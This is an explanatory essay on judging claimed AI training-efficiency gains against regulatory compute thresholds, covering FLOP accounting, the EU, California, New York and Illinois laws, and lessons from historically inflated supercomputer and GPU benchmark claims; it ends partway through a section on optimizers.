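# How to scrutinise claimed AI efficiency breakthroughs that bear on compute-based oversight

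## Compute thresholds and the claims that could weaken them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as a multiplication. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used training compute to identify models that need extra oversight. Developers whose models exceed a fixed amount, known as a compute threshold, take on duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents.

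A compute threshold rests on the assumption that nobody can build a powerful model without a great deal of computation. Researchers and companies regularly announce results that seem to undercut this assumption. In an efficiency claim, a developer is said to reach a specified result with less of a specified resource than before. If the resource is training compute and the claim is true, a model with the abilities lawmakers had in mind can fall below the threshold, and forecasts of when such abilities will become widely affordable have to move earlier. If the claim is inflated, a regulator who acts on it may rewrite a rule that was working. Telling true claims from inflated ones is a measurement problem, starting with how the compute is counted.

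### Counting training compute

The word "compute" can be confusing because people use it for both an amount and a speed. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's data sheet gives operations per second, which corresponds to the car's speed.

Anyone who knows the hardware behind a training run can estimate the run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 chip-weeks, or some 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Real runs fall short of the rated speed because processors spend time waiting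 for data and for one another, so a careful estimate includes a utilisation factor. At an average of 40 per cent of the rated speed, the same ten-week run needs about 13,000 chips.

The other route starts from the model. A dense model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on every piece of text. For such a model the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change requires a second pass, backwards through the model, at roughly twice the cost. Two operations plus four make six. A dense model with 400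 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because the model contains many sub-networks and only a few of them work on any given token. Training a model with 400 billion total parameters but 40 billion active on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the dense figure. Using the total would overstate the run's compute tenfold, and a comparison that uses total parameters for an old model and active parameters for a new one can make a bookkeeping error look like a large efficiency gain.

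The formula also omits the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to each other and which takes more compute as the text gets longer, and the recomputation of intermediate results, which many developers do to save memory. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for counting compute, but argue that the details are not critical while the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30 per cent disagreement over the count equals a little more than two months of growth. Their argument is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know roughly when a class of models will reach a threshold, but it doesn't help in assessing a claimed saving of 30 per cent, because the choice between two defensible ways of counting could create or erase a saving of that size.

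### The legal thresholds in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, which triggered reporting requirements at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Four laws now include a compute threshold, one in the European Union and three in American states.

The European threshold is the lowest. Under Article 51 of the *AI Act*, the Union's general law on AI, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to the Commission, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and its powers to enforce them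 began a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still be subject to these duties.

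The American states set a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law through SB 315. In all three states, the heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The duties attached to each threshold differ in the details.

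| Law | Threshold | Timing | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
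| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | From 2027, audits from 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |

California's civil penalties reach $1 million per violation. New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

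None of the four figures appears to have changed in 2026, but the text around them has, and New York's changes bear directly on efficiency. As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million. It had a separate test for models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model once its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced the compute-based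 test for large developers with one based on revenue. The amended definition of a frontier model has no separate test for distilled models, so a small model distilled from a very large one now qualifies only if its own operation count is high enough.

An internal European Commission note listed a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, though experts and national governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, mainly concerns other parts of the Act. It postpones the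 rules for high-risk systems, bans certain systems that generate sexual material without consent, and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technological developments make this necessary. The article lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of such developments, so a well-supported efficiency claim is a legal ground for changing the threshold.

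### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what it misses

Regulators could instead base thresholds on tested abilities, the number of users or an expert estimate of risk. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and risk estimates track danger more closely than compute does, but they favour compute because a regulator can get an estimate of it before a large training run begins. Developers plan the chips and data in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use, while nobody can test a model until it exists. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud provider can confirm how much processing a customer used without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

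The California Legislature wrote similar considerations into SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A replacement for the operation count would have to do well on the same points.

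Compute is useful for oversight only if it is related to what models can do. The link comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. But practical abilities do not always improve as smoothly as loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Compute is even less closely related to harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

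Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while using a small fraction of the original operations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from this later stage, including from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, although larger initial training runs still help.

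Both defences of compute thresholds conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter, identifying models for regulators to examine more closely before choosing safeguards. A threshold used this way can tolerate a fair amount of error. If a new method really cut the compute needed by a third, the result would change only for models near the threshold, but a real tenfold cut would let through models of the kind the filter was meant to catch. The size of a claimed gain therefore matters as much as whether it is real.

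### Compute-equivalent gain and the erosion of a fixed line

Efficiency claims arrive in many forms: a percentage saved, a speed-up, a better score from the same budget. Compute-equivalent gain puts them on one scale. It is the factor by which the old method would need more training compute to match the new one. Suppose the new method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and the old method reaches the same level only with compute C′. Then

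compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a new training recipe achieves with 10^24 FLOP what the old one achieved with 3 × 10^24, the gain is 3. A 50 per cent saving is a gain of 2, and a 90 per cent saving is a gain of 10.

The definition leaves open the old method, the measure of performance and the amount of compute at which the methods are compared, and a different choice of any of these can change the result. It is especially sensitive to the measure of performance, because loss falls so slowly with compute that small errors in measuring it become large errors in stated efficiency. Under a simplified scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a loss 1 per cent lower corresponds to an efficiency gain of (1/0.99)^20, or about 1.22, and a loss 5 per cent lower to a gain of about 2.8. If the old method was slightly under-tuned, so that its loss came out 5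 per cent too high, the comparison would overstate the new method's gain by a factor of nearly three.

Gains that accumulate across the field wear down a fixed threshold by compounding. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then what takes C₀ today will take

C₀ / g^t

after t years. Start with a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP, the European line. At a threefold fall each year, four years divide the requirement by 81, to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At a tenfold fall, four years divide it by 10,000, and the same capability takes 10^21. The two results differ by a factor of more than 120, so a forecast depends heavily on the yearly rate, for which published estimates vary; *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that amounts to about 2.5-fold a year. From the other side, a developer who spends exactly 10^25 FLOP after four years of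 threefold progress gets what would have taken 8.1 × 10^26 at the start.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much time a single announced gain saves. If efficiency normally triples each year, a one-off tenfold gain on top of that trend moves progress ahead by about two years and one month, while a twofold gain moves it ahead by about seven and a half months. A regulator who believes a claim of a tenfold gain when the true gain is twofold will therefore expect cheap, capable models almost a year and a half too early. The calculation applies only to gains beyond the trend, since adding a gain that is part of the year's usual improvement would count it twice.

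A compute threshold erodes as the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. It has still captured the largest models so far, because leading developers have tended to combine better methods with larger compute budgets, which has moved their training runs further above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad and too narrow, as it covers more and more models, some of them unremarkable by current standards, while models just below it become more capable. Heim and Koessler see grounds for moving a threshold in either direction.

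### Which savings touch a training threshold

Many efficiency claims have no bearing on compute thresholds because the resource they save is not training compute. Headlines tend to use the same words, such as "cheaper" or "lighter", for savings in different resources. The table sorts the common kinds of claimed saving by their effect on a model's operation count.

| Resource saved | Typical claim | Effect on a training threshold |
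|---|---|---|
| Training operations | A new architecture or training method reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP | Direct |
| Training operations, through distillation | A small model learns from a large one at a fraction of the compute | Direct for the small model's own run; the large model's compute is already spent |
| Money | A developer trains a comparable model for far fewer dollars | Only to the extent that operations fell; cheaper chips or electricity leave the count alone |
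| Energy | A training run uses less electricity | Only to the extent that operations fell |
| Memory | A compressed model fits on fewer or smaller chips | None; affects the cost of running the model |
| Inference time | A model answers faster or serves more users per chip | None; affects the cost of running the model |

The rows on money and energy cause the most trouble because a real saving in either may not involve fewer operations. For example, many chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so training with the shorter numbers can considerably reduce the bill and the training time. But a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is still one operation, so 6 × N × D comes out the same. The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, regardless of the length of the numbers.

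Compression belongs entirely to the lower part of the table. Quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, can shrink the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example from 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of a trained model, can shrink it further. Training the model still took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and compressing it afterwards doesn't reduce that total. Compression can raise the total slightly, because developers often retrain a compressed model to recover lost performance, and the state definitions add later fine-tuning by the developer to the original run. A report that a frontier-level model now fits on a laptop is therefore evidence about who can run such a model, not about whether anyone can train one with less compute.

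Making a model cheaper to run does not change its training compute, but it can still affect the reasoning behind a compute threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe models that can improve their answers by working longer on them. If each token costs a quarter as much, such a model can do four times as much work on a problem for the same money. It may then solve tasks that were previously too expensive to attempt.

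## How supercomputer performance was inflated and what the field did about it

Supercomputer performance reports were inflated for a period around 1990, and some of the scientists involved documented this in detail. The inflation grew out of competition between vector and parallel computers. Most researchers with large calculations used vector supercomputers, chiefly from the American firm Cray, in which a few very fast processors each applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Parallel computers such as the nCUBE and the Connection Machine divided the work among hundreds or thousands of slower processors. In *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers*, Hager credits Seymour Cray, the firm's founder, with comparing the choice to ploughing a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens.

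By the late 1980s the parallel machines matched or beat the Crays on peak speed, the rate a computer would reach if all its processors were busy all the time. Getting real programs to run near that rate was much harder. David Bailey, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, saw how colleagues disguised this difficulty and wrote a mock guide to their methods, *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991), based on recent papers and talks. Eleven of the methods use the six mechanisms below, and the twelfth is to show pretty pictures and not discuss performance.

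| Mechanism | Bailey's mock advice | Why the result comes out too high |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal precision | Compare your 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results | Many machines handle 32-bit numbers nearly twice as fast |
| Kernel passed off as application | Time only the inner loop of the program | The timing omits set-up and data movement |
| Weak or obsolete baseline | Hand-tune your own code and leave the Cray code untuned; pick an old rival; time the rival on a busy machine | The gap includes differences in effort, age and load |
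| Projection to a full machine | Multiply up from a small system, or quietly enlarge the problem along with the machine | Few programs speed up in proportion to the number of processors |
| Inflated operation counts | Count repeated operations; choose an algorithm that does more arithmetic | The rate rises although the answer comes no sooner |
| Flattering ratios | Quote processor utilisation, speed-up over a slowed-down single processor, or peak speed per dollar | A ratio can look excellent when the running time is poor |

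Amdahl's law explains the size of two of these errors. Végh (2020), in *How Deep the Machine Learning Can Be*, gives it in a form equivalent to

S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α / N)

where N is the number of processors, α the share of the work that they can divide among themselves, and S the speed-up over a single processor. The formula also covers kernels, if α stands for the kernel's share of the running time and N for how much faster the kernel has become. When a kernel that took 80 per cent of the time runs ten times faster, the whole application runs only 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster.

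The error can be larger for projections. In a 2004 talk that reused the title *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses*, Bailey cites results from 8,192 processors that researchers had multiplied up to estimate performance on 65,536. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of a program's work can run in parallel. Amdahl's law then gives a speed-up of 891 on 8,192 processors and 985 on 65,536, whereas multiplying the first figure by eight gives about 7,130. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by giving the larger machine a larger problem. This test, known as scaled speed-up, is legitimate, but it doesn't measure how much faster the larger machine solves the same problem, so readers need to know when it has been used.

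### Cases from refereed papers

Some readers took the 1991 article as an attack on computer makers, partly because the magazine's editors had changed "scientists" to "vendors" in an introductory paragraph. Bailey used examples from published papers in *Misleading Performance Reporting in the Supercomputing Field* (1992) to make clear that he had meant scientists, and he repeated several of the examples in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (2009). He withheld the authors' names both times.

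One paper compared an nCUBE with a Cray X-MP on a defence application. These are the timings behind its main plot:

| Objects in the problem | Parallel machine | Vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 min 18 s | 16 s |
| 40 | 9 min 11 s | 26 s |
| 80 | 11 min 59 s | 57 s |
| 160 | 15 min 7 s | 2 min 11 s |
| 990 | 21 min 32 s | 19 min 0 s |
| 9,600 | 31 min 36 s | 3 h 11 min 50 s (estimate) |

The paper's graph plots the times on an evenly spaced axis from 0 to 10,000 objects. Five of the six sizes fall in the leftmost tenth, and the lines running to the last point fill the rest, so the parallel machine appears to lead almost everywhere. In fact the Cray vector machine won at every size timed on both computers, by a factor of 31 at the smallest. The authors never ran the largest problem on the Cray and estimated its time instead. Their estimate is not absurd, since scaling up the 990-object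 run in proportion gives about 3 hours 4 minutes. But the parallel machine's sixfold advantage at that size depends on this estimate, which is for one of the Cray's four processors running a program the authors admitted they had not optimised for it.

Tuning alone could easily account for a sixfold difference in measured speed. Another author reported in a paper that a fragment of code ran at 741 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second) on a Connection Machine CM-2 and only 18 on a Cray-2, a ratio of 41. The Cray version processed a three-dimensional grid in rows of 16 numbers, which are too short for a vector processor to run efficiently. Bailey merged the three nested loops into a single long one and measured 160 megaflops on the Cray-2 at NASA Ames, which cuts the ratio to 4.6, though a newer compiler may explain part of the improvement. The CM-2 had also worked on 32-bit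 numbers and the Cray on 64-bit ones, and the Cray had used only one of its four processors. Adjusting for these two differences could put the Cray ahead. The paper's later journal version did not include the comparison.

Other papers reported timings that had not been measured. One team compared its measured nCUBE-2 timings with 33 figures for a Cray and a CM-2, 17 of which were projections or estimates. The team marked these 17 with asterisks, and Bailey saw no attempt to mislead, but he doubted that everyone who quoted the figures would include the asterisks. Another author put the timings for a 64K-processor CM-2 in parentheses without explaining why. Bailey noticed that the column was identical to the one for a 16K machine, shifted down by one row, and concluded that the author had calculated it. He also judged that at most two points on the four curves in a plot of fluid dynamics timings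 were clearly real measurements.

The most roundabout claim was that a program ran as fast on a quarter of a CM-2 as on one processor of a Cray-2. The author had not run it on a Cray-2. Thirteen pages after the abstract, the paper gave a time of 909 seconds on a Convex C210, a much smaller computer, with the remark that in the author's experience a C210 was about a quarter as fast as one Cray-2 processor. That implies a Cray-2 time of about 227 seconds. A quarter of a CM-2 took 272 seconds, so even on the author's assumption it was about 20 per cent slower than claimed. The assumption was also unreliable, because the relative speed of two computers can vary several-fold with the program and the tuning.

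### Counting only the necessary work

A megaflops figure can mislead even if the computer performed every operation counted. Bailey's best illustration comes from a legitimate study in which researchers used several numerical methods to solve the same equation, which describes how a substance drifts and spreads. He calculated each method's speed first from the operations the machine actually performed, and then from the number required by multigrid, the method that needs the fewest operations to solve the equation.

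| Method | Operations performed | Time (seconds) | Megaflops, as performed | Megaflops, by the best method's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi | 3.82 × 10^12 | 2,127 | 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Gauss-Seidel | 1.21 × 10^12 | 883 | 1,365 | 2.41 |
| Least squares | 2.59 × 10^11 | 185 | 1,400 | 11.51 |
| Multigrid | 2.13 × 10^9 | 6.7 | 318 | 318 |

Multigrid finishes in under seven seconds, while Jacobi takes 35 minutes because it performs about 1,800 times as many operations. Yet Jacobi ranks first in operations per second and multigrid last. Jacobi's extra arithmetic suits parallel hardware very well, so it keeps the processors busy. Bailey also mentions a paper whose author computed a discrete Fourier transform directly, in 8n² operations, when the standard fast algorithm needs about 5n log₂ n. For 1,024 data points, the direct method does 164 times the necessary work.

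Bailey therefore wanted everyone to use the operation count of the best practical serial algorithm, meaning the number of operations an efficient program on a single processor would need to reach the same answer. Researchers could still use a method that needed more operations if it suited their machine, but the extra operations would not count towards their reported speed. With the count fixed, the rate is a constant divided by the running time, so ranking by rate and ranking by time give the same order. Bailey admitted that he and his co-authors had broken this rule when they multiplied matrices with Strassen's algorithm, which needs fewer operations than the textbook method, but quoted speeds based on the textbook count.

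### Nine guidelines, and who was to blame

Bailey observed that nobody could accuse the authors of breaking the rules when the field had never set any. He proposed nine guidelines, which later sections adapt to AI:

1. Follow the rules of any standard benchmark, and compare only truly comparable results.
2. Report measured performance, not projections.
3. Tune both sides of a comparison to a similar level.
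4. Prefer running times, ideally by the clock on the wall, to operation rates.
5. Calculate any operation rates from a consistent count, preferably that of the best practical serial algorithm.
6. Measure speed-up against a reasonably tuned single-processor program, and explain any change in problem size.
7. Disclose anything else that would affect the interpretation, such as 32-bit arithmetic or hand-written machine-level code.
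8. Make sure that abstracts, figures and tables do not mislead when someone reads them alone.
9. Describe the hardware, software, algorithms, tuning and timing method fully enough for others to reproduce the result.

The eighth guideline applies most directly to the published cases. Bailey could usually spot the problem because the authors had disclosed it somewhere in the text, though the abstract or the plot gave the flattering version. He thought few if any of them had meant to deceive. He blamed scientists' natural enthusiasm for their own work, pressure from managers to justify the machines' multimillion-dollar prices, and reviewers who shared that enthusiasm. Referees had formally reviewed all but four of the papers. In both 1992 and 2009 he wrote that he saw no evidence that the problem was out of control.

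In a harsher talk in 2004, Bailey said that some published experiments had never taken place as described, and that some scientists had accepted free computer time or research money from vendors without disclosing it. He also described overselling in the early 1990s followed by several years of company failures and funding cuts, although the sequence alone does not prove that the overselling caused them. Bailey picked his cases from his own files, so they show that such faults could pass peer review but not how common they were.

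### Fixed benchmarks

Many of the twelve ways stop working if everyone runs the same problem under the same rules. Bailey and his colleagues at NASA Ames did this in 1991 with the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, eight test problems drawn from fluid dynamics. They specified the problems on paper, so that programmers could write code suited to their own machines, but fixed the problem sizes, required 64-bit arithmetic and included a check that the answer was correct.

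Even with a fixed set of tests, researchers can choose which results to report. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2017) describes a fictional scientist, Garth, who has written a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. Garth reports that it beats a rival by 20 per cent on three of the NAS problems, but leaves out one on which it crashed and another on which it was 20 per cent slower. When he adds the problem on which it was slower, the average of the four ratios still shows a 10 per cent gain. But that problem takes much longer to run than the others, so the four together take about 10 per cent longer than with the rival compiler.

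LINPACK, the best-known benchmark in supercomputing, requires entrants to solve a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 project has ranked computers by their LINPACK results twice a year since 1993. The organisers credit every program with roughly 2n³/3 operations for n equations, whatever method it uses, so extra arithmetic does not raise the score. A listed result also requires a run on the actual machine. These rules prevented anyone who wanted a place on the list from using unequal precision, projected results or inflated operation counts.

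It did not prevent the speed of a kernel from being presented as the speed of a whole application. Solving dense equations consists mostly of multiplying blocks of numbers already close to the processor, while many scientific programs spend their time fetching scattered data from memory. A second test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), imitates such programs, and the TOP500 organisers now also publish its results. A third, HPL-MxP, allows arithmetic at lower precision. The table gives 2026 results for four of the largest machines, in exaflops (10^18 operations per second) and petaflops (10^15).

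| Machine | LINPACK (exaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of LINPACK | Mixed precision (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 16.7 |
| Frontier, United States | 1.35 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 11.4 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.01 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.6 |

Végh remarks that a supercomputer has a different efficiency for each benchmark. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts LineShine's LINPACK result at about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, while its HPCG score in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) is less than 1 per cent of that peak. Both are honest measurements of the same computer. Rankings also depend on the benchmark. Japan's Fugaku is outside the top five on LINPACK but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

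Projections can also be too pessimistic. Végh argued in 2020 that adding processors would start to reduce performance at somewhat under ten million, but LineShine reached its 80 per cent with 13.8 million cores.

### Lower precision as a separate event

The mixed-precision test turned the first of Bailey's twelve ways into an open competition. In this test, the program does most of its arithmetic with short numbers, then corrects the answer in repeated steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. In 2019 researchers ran an early version on the Summit computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and reached 445 petaflops, against 148.6 on standard LINPACK. Both tests credit the same number of operations, so Summit solved the equations about three times as fast. This doesn't mean the machine could perform 445 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, and the gain depends on a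 test problem for which the corrections work well.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the hardware. According to IT-Online, the June 2026 mixed-precision results were 3.6 times the standard score for LineShine, which has no graphics processors, 9.2 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for CHIE-4, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. In Bailey's day, confusing 32-bit with 64-bit results produced an error of a factor of about two. Confusing the two LINPACK tests today can produce an error of a factor of more than 20. It would also put the wrong machine first, since LineShine leads the standard list but ranks fourth at mixed precision. Specialists largely avoid this confusion because the two tests have separate lists with separate names.

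Clear rules encouraged people to prepare specially for the test. By 2004 Bailey had collected five new ways to fool the masses, including quoting the best of dozens of runs, running on an otherwise idle machine, and using operating-system or compiler settings unsuitable for everyday work. A benchmark with a prize measures what a computer can do after months of preparation for that benchmark, and ordinary users may get much lower performance.

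### The hundredfold graphics processor

Weak baselines became a problem again when programmers began using graphics processors (GPUs) for general calculation. By 2010, many papers reported that a GPU ran some program 10 to 1,000 times faster than a conventional processor (CPU). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) chose 14 kernels suited to GPUs, including matrix multiplication, sorting and image filtering. They tuned each one for both an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU, and found that the GPU was 2.5 times faster on average.

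The two chips' specifications suggest where a factor of 100 could come from. The GTX280 had 240 arithmetic units running at 1.3 gigahertz. The Core i7 had four cores running at 3.2 gigahertz, each able to work on four numbers at once, or 16 in total. Multiplying units by clock speed gives about 311 for the GPU and 51 for the CPU, a ratio of six. But a simple CPU program uses one core and handles one number at a time, which leaves 15/16 of the CPU's capacity idle and raises the ratio to 97. This rough count ignores memory speed and special-purpose circuits, but it shows that an untuned baseline is enough to make a single-digit advantage look like a hundredfold one.

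Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sold the CPU. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, mrb objected that they had compared a recent Intel chip with a two-year-old GPU that was two generations behind. The objection is fair, and the choice of rival is one of Bailey's twelve ways, but correcting for it does not support the larger claims. If each missing generation had doubled the GPU's speed, its average advantage would have been tenfold, at the very bottom of the range in the literature. The advantage also varied widely between kernels, and the figure in CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs* comes from the kernel on which the GPU did best. Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues (2010), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had no chip to sell. In *On the limits of GPU acceleration*, they tuned three scientific calculations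 for both kinds of processor and concluded that GPUs had a far more modest advantage than the headlines implied.

Massively parallel machines replaced the Crays, and GPUs later became the standard hardware for AI. The claims made for them in 1990 and 2010 were exaggerated, but both technologies were better for a growing range of work. An inflated number is a reason to revise estimates of an advance's size and perhaps its date, but it is poor evidence that the advance will fail.

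### What researchers still left out

Hoefler and Belli supplied the denominator that Bailey's collection lacked. For a survey first published in 2015, they drew a random sample of 120 papers from three leading conferences over the years 2011 to 2014, ten papers per conference per year. They set aside 25 that reported no performance results. Among the rest:

- 39 papers reported a speed-up, and 15 of those did not specify the performance of the base case.
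- 51 summarised their data with a mean, and only four specified which kind.
- 15 mentioned any measure of variation between runs, and two gave confidence intervals.

Most papers described their hardware in enough detail, but not their software. Hoefler and Belli found no statistically significant improvement over the four years, though with 30 papers a year they could have detected only a large one. Their survey also can't show whether papers had improved since the "Twelve Ways" in 1991, but it does show that two decades later, readers of papers from the field's best conferences often could not work out what a speed-up meant.

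Hoefler and Belli's twelve rules overlap with Bailey's guidelines on baselines, disclosure and plots, and their main addition is statistics. Running times vary mostly because something slows a run down, so the results tend to have a long tail of slow runs and don't follow a bell curve. In one of their examples, a scientist averages a million measurements of a network delay and reports 1.77 microseconds, with an interval from 1.765 to 1.775. But the data don't fit a bell curve, and a sound interval runs from 1.6 to 1.9. Hoefler and Belli ask researchers to report confidence intervals, check the shape of the data before using standard formulas, and consider the median or other percentiles. They also want absolute values alongside every ratio and, where possible, the theoretical upper limit on performance. Reporting that limit would have exposed many claims of hundredfold speedups from GPUs.

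One of Hoefler's own results gave him reason for caution. In 2006 he reported that a communication library sped up a physics solver, with slightly better than proportional speed-up on 96 nodes. Nine years later, other researchers tried the published code on two newer systems and could not reproduce the gain. The original hardware had gone out of service, so nobody could establish whether the first result was wrong or specific to that machine.

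Satirical lists have continued to appear. Hager's has 16 "stunts", several of them Bailey's in new words, and Hoefler's *Benchmarking data science* (2022) describes twelve fallacies in measuring computing performance for data science, each with a recommendation. That people were still writing such lists after thirty years suggests that advice alone changed little. The practices that did change were mostly those in which someone other than the people reporting the performance set the problem, fixed the count and checked the answer.

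### Results that nobody has to submit

Even the TOP500 list covers only the machines whose owners choose to enter. JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer, had a LINPACK score in June 2026 but no HPCG score, because its operators had not submitted one. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exaflop-class machines but no longer took part. Seven months later, LineShine appeared on the list for the first time, in first place. Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the November list against 163 American ones, but these counts reflect willingness to submit as well as computing power.

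The gap is widest for AI. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centres take up the hardware. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026), a Russian trade report, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

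Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the TOP500 and MLPerf, a voluntary benchmark for AI hardware, had too few entries to show reliable trends. They compiled their own dataset from public sources and estimate that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. To estimate each supercomputer's speed, they had to multiply its number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised maximum, the peak figure Bailey warned against. An outsider who estimates training compute from such data still has to guess the utilisation factor, which only the company that ran the training knows.

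## Faster training methods and the baselines they are compared with

Many claims of more efficient training concern the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. For nearly a decade, most developers of language models used AdamW, which keeps running averages for every parameter and uses them to give each one its own step size. An optimizer that reaches the same result with less text lowers D in the formula 6 × N × D, and so directly reduces the operation count used in the laws. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten alternatives with claimed speed-ups over AdamW. The claimed speed-up is 1.4 times for one of them, 2 times for eight and 3 times for one. Most developers still stayed with AdamW, and controlled re-tests suggest that they had good reason to.

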